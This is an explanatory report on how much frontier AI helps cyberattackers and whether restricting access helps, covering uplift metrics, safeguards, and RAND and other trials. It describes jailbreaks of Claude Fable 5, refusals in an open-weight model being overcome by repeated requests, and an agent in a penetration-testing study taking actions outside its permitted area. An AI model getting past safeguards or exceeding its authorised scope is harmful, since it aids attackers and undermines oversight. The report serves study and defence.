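# Measuring How Much Frontier AI Helps Cyberattackers, and Restricting Access as a Safeguard

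## Background on cyberattacks, AI models and the people who might use them

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt a computer system, or take information from it, without permission from the people responsible for it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at writing software, and breaking software takes much of the same skill. The strongest models of 2026 can search a program for flaws and write code that exploits any they find. Defenders want this ability so they can find and repair flaws, but attackers want it too, and the text of a request is often not enough to tell for certain which of them sent it.

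Developers and governments therefore have to ask how much AI models help attackers, and whether controlling who may use the strongest models reduces the harm. Answering the first question does not settle the second. A model might help attackers a great deal while restrictions on it achieve little, for example because attackers can get something nearly as good elsewhere. If a model helps attackers only slightly, even a perfectly enforced restriction would prevent little harm, and it would still keep some defenders from using the model.

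### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists usually break an intrusion into stages. The best-known list, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses this list to work out where AI could help an attacker most.

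For most purposes, it is enough to divide an attack into four stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the attacker learns what software the target runs, who works there, and which of its machines face the internet. In the second, the attacker gets in, either through a flaw in the software or by deceiving an employee into handing over a password. The first machine an attacker reaches is rarely the one that matters, so in the third stage the attacker moves through the network from machine to machine, gaining wider permissions along the way. Specialists call this lateral movement, and it has no stage of its own in the Lockheed Martin list. In the fourth, the attacker achieves the goal, which might be copying customer records, locking up files and demanding payment for their return, or shutting down equipment.

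A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as open another customer's invoices in an online shop. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that collects every invoice in that shop. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. The invoice flaw is a zero-day until the shop's programmers learn of it. Attackers do not always need a zero-day. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix.

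Flaws are common, yet most organisations are not under successful attack most of the time, partly because attacks take skill. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the difficulty of researching vulnerabilities, writing exploits and carrying out elaborate deception of employees has limited complex attacks to people with money and staff. They note that an expert can take months to discover a single zero-day.

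The other part is labour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At that rate, an expert working full time would complete about eight such attacks a month, even though the network is small and weakly defended.

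An attacker must also succeed at every stage of the chain. If, for illustration, an attacker had an independent 50% chance of getting through each of the four stages, one attempt in sixteen would succeed. Assistance that made one stage certain would raise this only to one in eight, while assistance that made all four certain would make every attempt succeed. Real stages differ widely in difficulty, and speeding up an easy one helps attackers much less than speeding up a hard one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most resources, and ask whether a model reduces the resources needed.

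### The attackers

Four kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in the debate about AI, and they lack different things.

Novices have little or no technical background. Without help, they can run tools that other people have made, but they get stuck when a tool fails. Technically able people without security training, whom writers often group with novices, can use a model's help more easily. A data analyst, for example, can read code, follow an error message and tell when advice has not worked. AISI calls this level "technical non-expert" when it grades its test tasks, and places three levels above it: apprentice (roughly one to three years of security experience), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (ten or more).

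Organised criminals attack for money. They can divide the work among specialists and buy what they cannot make, so a lack of skill limits them less than it limits a lone beginner. The hours their people can work are probably a bigger limit. State services (intelligence agencies, military units and the groups that work for them) employ experts and can spend months on one target. Security companies call the most capable of these groups advanced persistent threats.

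It isn't obvious which of the four a strong model helps most, or whose gain would do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that its members' safety policies focus on low-skilled people and generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum explains that such groups may get less immediate value from the tools, but adds that they could do great harm. It also leaves open how to compare a small gain for each of many novices with a large gain for one group planning one large attack. A rule that works against the novices, such as checking the identity of ordinary customers, may do nothing to stop that group.

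### From advice to action

Early chatbots could only give advice, so a person still had to judge and correct the answer and carry out the operation. Google's threat-intelligence staff catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give are mostly modest, such as doing background research on a target organisation, getting help with a script or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. They concluded in 2025 that the models of that time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

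Agents have changed this. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through many steps without a person directing each one. For example, an agent told to repair a faulty program runs it, reads the error, edits the code and tries again until the fault is gone. Companies now build commercial models for this kind of work. InfoQ (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as carrying out multi-step tasks directly in software, such as filling in forms, installing and testing programs, and dealing with problems that appear on the screen.

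An AI model that only gives advice can make up for some of an attacker's missing skill, but the attacker still has to spend the time carrying out the attack. An AI agent can do that work too. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about fully autonomous systems, which could run continuously and attack many targets at once, whereas an attack that needs a human operator is limited by that operator's expertise and free time.

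Evaluators use two kinds of exercise to test what agents can do. The simpler is the *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a badly designed cipher. The other is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which a whole multi-step attack can run safely. AISI's 32-step company network, The Last Ones, is an example. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it from start to finish, in three of ten attempts.

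That record was soon beaten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a harder range, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. They did so without human help in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do, and a member of the public who asked for the same thing should get a different response.

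### Safeguards, and one model under two names

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer may train a model to decline when someone asks it to write ransomware. Safeguards can also affect who gets to use a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 has strict safeguards, and anyone can use it. Claude Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Some of them had been using its forerunner, Mythos Preview, since April.

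Much of the separation between the two comes from *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. If a user asks Fable 5 to build a chain of exploits, a classifier should catch the request and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then handles it. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, reasoning that a wide margin lets fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic reports that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A programmer who works on security code all day would presumably trigger them far more often.

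A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. In minor cases, the user gets only something that the classifiers were blocking out of caution. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, which Anthropic classes as a minor case.

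Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but it supported the classification by testing several older or less capable models, including some from other companies, and finding that they could do the same things. The US government nonetheless placed both models under export controls from 12 to 30 June 2026 after learning of the report. Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, and says it aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

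Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model in two versions. The public gets Fable, and organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This is a form of *trusted access*, in which a developer gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else.

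### The other models

OpenAI's strongest models are GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is the company's first to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the upper of two levels in its safety policy. OpenAI means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

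The name Sol also refers to more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model that OpenAI compares with GPT-6 Astra, and it never solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Sol is newer and shares a safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported the early November launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for vulnerability research.

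All of these are closed models, meaning their parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behavior) stay on computers the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor the traffic, add a classifier or close an account. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot control who uses it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example. The other open-weight families that matter most here, also Chinese, are Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models, which include DeepSeek V4-Pro.

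AISI describes advantages of open-weight models as well as risks. An organisation can run one privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. Researchers can study its inner workings directly, as some AISI staff do. But monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, which a developer gives up on release. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded model, but someone who holds the parameters can often remove them easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused a few of the tasks, but complied after the request was repeated a small number of times. A developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, because other people already have copies. In AISI's tests, the most capable models on cyber tasks have so far always been closed, with the best open-weight models some months behind.

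## What uplift means and what it is compared with

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Someone who breaks into a network with a model's help cannot also make the same attempt without it, so evaluators have to estimate what would have happened, usually by watching similar people work without the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several other ways organisations use the word. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while AISI uses the word only for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, a comparison that needs no human participants. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless the reader knows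 which model, task and people it refers to, and what those people would have used instead.

### Points and ratios

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it. There are two common ways to express the difference:

Uplift in percentage points = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Uplift as a ratio = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

The two can rank the same cases in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

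| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model | Points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| Experienced criminal | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.5 |

The model multiplies the novice's success rate by far more, but it adds more percentage points to the criminal's. If each of them made 100 attempts, the model would give the novice four extra successes and the criminal twenty. Percentage points are therefore the better guide to how much extra harm to expect from a given number of attempts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for stating increases in risk in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is a great many people, while 5% more deaths from shark attacks is hardly anyone.

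Ratios are also useful, mainly because they can be multiplied together when a model changes several things at once. But a ratio is undefined for a person who could never have succeeded alone, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Gains in percentage points are limited for people who already succeed often, so an expert with a 95% success rate can gain at most five points from any model.

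### Two baselines for one model

The figures in this example are also invented. An attacker has a 10% chance of success with no AI, a 26% chance with a model that anyone can download for free, and a 28% chance with a new model that a developer is about to release.

In 1,000 attempts, attackers would succeed 100 times with no AI, 260 times with the free model and 280 times with the new one. The new model's total uplift, measured against having no AI, is 28 − 10 = 18 percentage points. Its *marginal uplift*, measured against the best tools already available (here, the free model), is 28 − 26 = 2 percentage points.

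A newspaper could report that the new model nearly triples an attacker's chance of success, and the developer could reply that withholding it would prevent only 20 of the 280 successes, because attackers would use the free model instead. Both claims would be true, because they compare the new model with different alternatives. Someone deciding whether to release the new model should mostly care about the 2-point difference between it and the free model. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security should care about something close to the 18-point difference between the new model and no model, since the attackers it faces will have one model or the other.

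The word "marginal" does not always make clear which comparison a writer means. In a widely cited definition, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the marginal risk of an open model as the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If web search corresponds to the 10% and a closed model to the 26%, this definition covers both answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates "marginal risk" against a world with no significant use of AI, so its method would give the larger figure.

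*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers' safety policies also do not consistently specify whether they compare a model with the technology of an earlier year, such as 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had indicated by October 2025 that they take competitors' models into account, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI defend this practice by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a rival offers the same ability without them.

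That reasoning is sound for a single decision, provided the developer knows what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers usually know either. A series of decisions creates a bigger problem. In the invented example, suppose ten more models follow, each adding 2 points to an attacker's chance of success. That chance rises from 28% to 48%, although no developer has added more than 2 points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope when developers justify each open-weight release by comparing it with earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a shifting baseline may hide a rise in absolute risk.

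Reporting both figures would avoid most of this confusion, but it requires more testing. Evaluators would need three conditions (no AI, the best existing model and the new model), while many studies have two.

### Capability, autonomy and risk

Capability is what a model can do in a test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran models as agents on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from human competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4%. These results don't measure uplift, because no attacker took part. A professional who could solve every task unaided might only save time by using either model, while a beginner might gain a great deal.

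Claude Fable 5 scored zero in the same tests. It refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, and Kassianik and colleagues attribute the score to its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. So a very capable model can give a particular user no uplift as long as its safeguards hold. Safeguards also affect what should count as an "available" tool when calculating marginal uplift, because a rival's model that refuses the attacker's requests is a weaker alternative than its test scores with safeguards off would suggest.

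Autonomy is how much the model does without a person, and it does not determine uplift. A model that could never run an attack alone may still help an attacker who is stuck on one step and needs only a good answer to one question. A fully autonomous agent may add little to the success rate of a team that already breaks into its targets nearly every time.

Risk is the harm to be expected, and it depends on more than the success rate:

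Expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures again, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If a model takes over the tedious parts of the work, the same attackers might make 3,000 attempts. With the same 10% success rate, the expected damage triples to $15 million a year, even though the uplift in success is zero. A trial that gave each participant one target and one day would miss this change.

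*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers are already willing to fail repeatedly, because a few successes are enough to make a profit when attempts are cheap.

Murray and colleagues built a fuller version of this calculation. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and they estimated how AI would change every factor in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated that 2025 AI raised total risk in seven of the nine. No single factor drove the increases, and attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The reasons given included that making more attempts raises an attacker's chance of being caught and that attackers lack the infrastructure to make more.

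These numbers are very rough. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts. In the one scenario where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, in some places more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their work is more useful for showing where people disagree. For example, two experts who agree on a model's skill can still reach very different totals because they disagree about how many people will use it.

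### What improves, and for whom

A model can help an attacker succeed more often, finish sooner, spend less or attack more targets. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish "capability uplift", which gives more people the skill for sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

Murray and colleagues define these gains as ratios. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift does the same for the number of attacks:

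Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

Multiplying the increase in success rate by the increase in attempts gives the growth in successful attacks. If the hypothetical model that raised success from 10% to 28% also tripled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 times as many successful attacks as with no AI. Murray and colleagues add target uplift, the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims, but they found no simple equation for it.

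Speed can understate uplift, because evaluators can time only the participants who finish. If a model lets weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times raise the average for the group with AI. Reporting speed and success separately helps avoid this problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports them separately for a RAND trial.

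The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works, and it can rise even as the success rate improves. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek v4 Flash would have solved 76.1% of the puzzles at $1.03 per solution with a spending limit of $0.80 per puzzle, and 86.4% at $1.45 per solution with a limit of $2.10. An attacker with thousands of possible victims might well prefer the lower limit, while one who has to get into a particular ministry would pay for the higher success rate.

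Novices usually have a low success rate that AI has plenty of room to improve, while experts who already succeed most of the time are more likely to save time, which they can use to attack more targets. A study that measures only success will therefore tend to find that novices benefit most, even if helping experts adds more to total harm. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios, neither less skilled nor more skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

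### Irregular's argument about cost

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, argues that the discussion should centre on cost. Irregular thinks early evaluations had an "autonomy-first bias" because they tested whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone, and so paid too little attention to progress on the individual steps. A model that reliably speeds up the bottleneck steps, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, changes the economics of the operation even if a person still directs it.

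Irregular uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the shortage of people capable of expert attacks. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert attacker because the few people with that skill have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. Many organisations have implicitly planned their security around this shortage.

Cheaper attacks could make smaller targets worth attacking. Ignoring the risk of arrest, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. In an invented example, an attempt costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of success, so only targets worth more than $20,000 are attractive. If a model cuts the cost to $200 and the chance stays at 10%, that threshold falls to $2,000. A large number of small organisations are then worth attacking, even though the model has not made the attacker any better at breaking in.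 Irregular adds that defenders have to deal with every alert the extra attempts produce, while an attacker can pick the weakest point.

Repeating an inexpensive attack helps only when the attempts are to some degree independent of each other. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if a well-defended target has fixed the flaw that every attempt relies on, the chance of success is close to zero, and even a thousand attempts would barely raise it. Repeated attempts may also alert the defenders, a risk that most tests leave out because nobody is defending the system. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests with active defenders for this reason.

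The reply has some historical support. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) looks at phishing, where attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT made such emails much easier to write from late 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet addresses. Writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

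That evidence counts against the idea that any saving leads to more attacks. It is weaker evidence against Irregular's version, which is about the bottleneck steps, and it dates from when models could only give advice. The reply is strongest for organisations that install fixes promptly and watch their networks, and the 50-person company may do neither. Even strong defences protect less reliably than they did, given that GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy range. Irregular seems right that evaluators should measure cost per success on the bottleneck steps. Whether the falling cost leads to many more successful attacks depends on how well the additional targets are defended, which a model's price and test scores don't measure.

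### When the agent does all the work

The definition of uplift assumes that a person is attempting a task and a model is helping. With an agent, the person may contribute only the request. Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, tested something close to this. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the challenges from the earlier trial, most of which the human participants had failed to solve even with chatbots. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

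The definition of uplift still applies when an agent does the work, because it compares outcomes regardless of who produced them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent succeeds 70% of the time. The uplift is 70 points for anyone who would never have succeeded alone, and 10 points for an expert who would have succeeded 60% of the time and passes on the same request. For complete novices, then, uplift equals the agent's own capability, measured as its success rate. The two thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum finds in most developers' safety policies, help for non-experts and autonomous attack, therefore start to describe the same event.

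People who use such an agent still have to choose the target, pay for the model and get it running, which Sperisen and colleagues say some non-technical users may find daunting. A criminal also has to turn access into money, for example by collecting a ransom without being traced, and no capture-the-flag task tests that. A novice's uplift may therefore be larger on these tasks than in committing a profitable crime.

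The definition fails only if no person is involved. If an agent attacked a system without anyone asking it to, there would be no human attacker's results to compare, though the formula for expected damage would still apply.

Marginal uplift is easier to measure when a novice contributes only the request. It is then the new agent's success rate minus that of the best agent the novice could otherwise get to do the job, and evaluators can measure both rates without recruiting participants.

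## Trials with human participants

When a person still does part of the work, evaluators cannot determine the uplift from the model's own test scores, so they have to observe people doing the tasks. The most direct method is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to work with the model or without it (the control group). Everyone gets the same tasks and amount of time.

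Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared teams in its three-day NeuroGrid contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports that 73.3% of those with agents succeeded, against 46% of the others. The agents may well have helped, but teams that knew how to connect an agent to a competition were probably stronger to begin with, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. Random assignment tends to place strong and weak participants in both groups in similar proportions.

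### Design choices

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Several of the problems they described affect how to interpret the results of any such study.

Researchers cannot recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins, who have different motives and less to lose. They usually sort participants into skill tiers, because an average over beginners and experienced programmers could hide a large gain for one group. They also have to fix the tasks in advance, so they can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

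The control group's tools set the baseline for measuring uplift. Some studies allow only an internet search, while others provide different software or even a human expert. Keeping the control group away from AI is also hard, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to participants' success rate, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits equally. The trial would show an uplift of only 15 points. Researchers try to prevent this with restricted laptops and blocked websites. Some also offer an amnesty afterwards so that participants who broke the rules will admit it and the researchers can exclude their data.

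Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. The model may change too. An interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a publicly available model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

### The RAND trial

RAND ran its trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. Aguirre and colleagues gave them eight hours for challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges were arranged as three attack chains, and participants had to work through a series of questions to reach the end of each. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

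Very few people completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

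The AI models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped people with safeguards on. This is the right test of a public chatbot as a novice would find it, but it probably understates how much the same models could help someone who had got past the safeguards.

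### What "statistically insignificant" means here

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result may mean that the model has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one.

RAND's summary gives the 18 points as a single figure, without a confidence interval (a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well). An invented example shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose 80 novices took part, 40 in each group, and 10 completed the chain without AI while 17 completed it with AI. The rates are 25% and 42.5%, so the uplift is 17.5 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people, is

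√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁) = √(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.425 × 0.575/40) ≈ 0.104

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two groups. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −3 to +38 points. Zero is inside the interval, so the result is insignificant. But an uplift of 30 points is inside it too, and that would be alarming.

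A trial's *statistical power* is the chance that it detects a real effect. If the true rates were 25% and 43%, a trial with 40 people in each group would get a significant result only about 40% of the time. Reaching the usual 80% power would take about 105 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 180. It also recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval rather than whether the effect is significant, which seems clearly better for a trial like RAND's.

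The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker. If both estimates were as uncertain as the one in the example, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 29 points. RAND calls its evidence of higher uplift among novices limited, and basing a policy on it would be a mistake. Mitchell's report on NeuroGrid describes the opposite pattern, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones, though that comparison was not randomised.

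*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how closely a single novice with AI could approach the results of people who had attempted a national cybersecurity challenge. A case study like this can suggest how beginners learn, but it cannot separate the AI's effect from the novice's talent.

### Tasks that nearly everyone fails

With the two harder chains, the problem is that too few participants may finish to show how much AI helps. Suppose a chain has five steps, and AI raises a participant's chance of getting through each one from 30% to 50%. The chance of finishing the chain would rise only from 0.2% (0.3⁵) to 3.1% (0.5⁵). With 78 people in each group, researchers should expect about 0.2 completions without AI and 2.4 with it, and they could see none in either group. Counting steps would be more informative, because participants would get through an average of about 1.0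 steps with AI before getting stuck, against 0.4 without it. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend measuring sub-tasks for this reason.

If none of 78 people with AI finished a chain, their true success rate would probably be below 4%, which rules out a large uplift in completion with those models in that amount of time. The result wouldn't show how close they came, or whether a slightly better model would let many of them finish.

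A trial in biology had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that together model a way of making viruses from genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the completion rates provide little evidence about whether AI helped with individual tasks.

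### Getting started and carrying on

RAND found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would help equally with every task. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Without help, for example, a beginner who has never used a command line might give up after ten minutes, while one with a chatbot might get the first tool working and carry on.

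If that is right, 2025 chatbots would have increased the number of people who attempt attacks more than they increased the chance that a serious attack succeeds. RAND recommends that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer.

The pattern has another possible explanation. Fewer novices reach the later questions, so there is less data on them. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable only at the start, and AI may have helped some weaker participants reach later questions that they then struggled with. The participants who reach those questions with AI are therefore no longer comparable to those who reach them without it. The onboarding effect is plausible, but the finding that AI helped less with execution is less certain than it looks.

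### The same challenges with agents

The trial's results already looked very outdated by June 2026, when RAND published the follow-up in which Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues ran the follow-up with Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. They concluded that AI available in April 2026 had put these attacks within reach of anyone who could install Claude Code.

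No novices took part, so this was not a second trial. The claim that novices could do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how little the researchers contributed. In one case a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly repaired, but it also means at least one run had a head start. The targets were passive, with nobody watching for intruders.

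The two RAND results are compatible because the later one involved newer models and an agent instead of a chatbot. Participants using a chatbot could make mistakes when describing the problem, judging the answer or typing in the commands, whereas Claude Code did all three itself. RAND's comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour student contest with 17 new challenges. All participants had an AI assistant, so there was no control group. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges. The best combination cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that the participants' prompts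 were often the bottleneck, because they were vague or left out information the model needed. Many participants blamed the AI for errors that the agents did not run into.

The model mattered too, since all the agent software performed about equally badly with weaker models. It seems likely that both their models and their own part in the conversation held RAND's novices back, and that Claude Code removed much of each obstacle. Skill with AI also partly substituted for skill in security. Participants who knew little about security but a lot about using AI got competitive scores, while those with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial that puts all "novices" in one tier would mix these two groups.

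### People working with agents

Unlike the two RAND studies, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had agents. The participants did penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses, so the results are also evidence about help to defenders. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other had to work without AI. The researchers chose this model partly because it would not often refuse to do authorised testing.

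Participants had eight hours to attack a simulated network in which only the outer zone faced the internet. Two experts graded each weakness that participants found and demonstrated, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. A third expert settled disagreements. The researchers also had the agent attack the network on its own.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
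|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted area (total) | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a highly statistically significant difference. Only 15% of participants without AI reached the internal network, compared with 65% of those with it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval that ignores the pairing runs from 24 to 76 points, and even the low end would be a substantial uplift.

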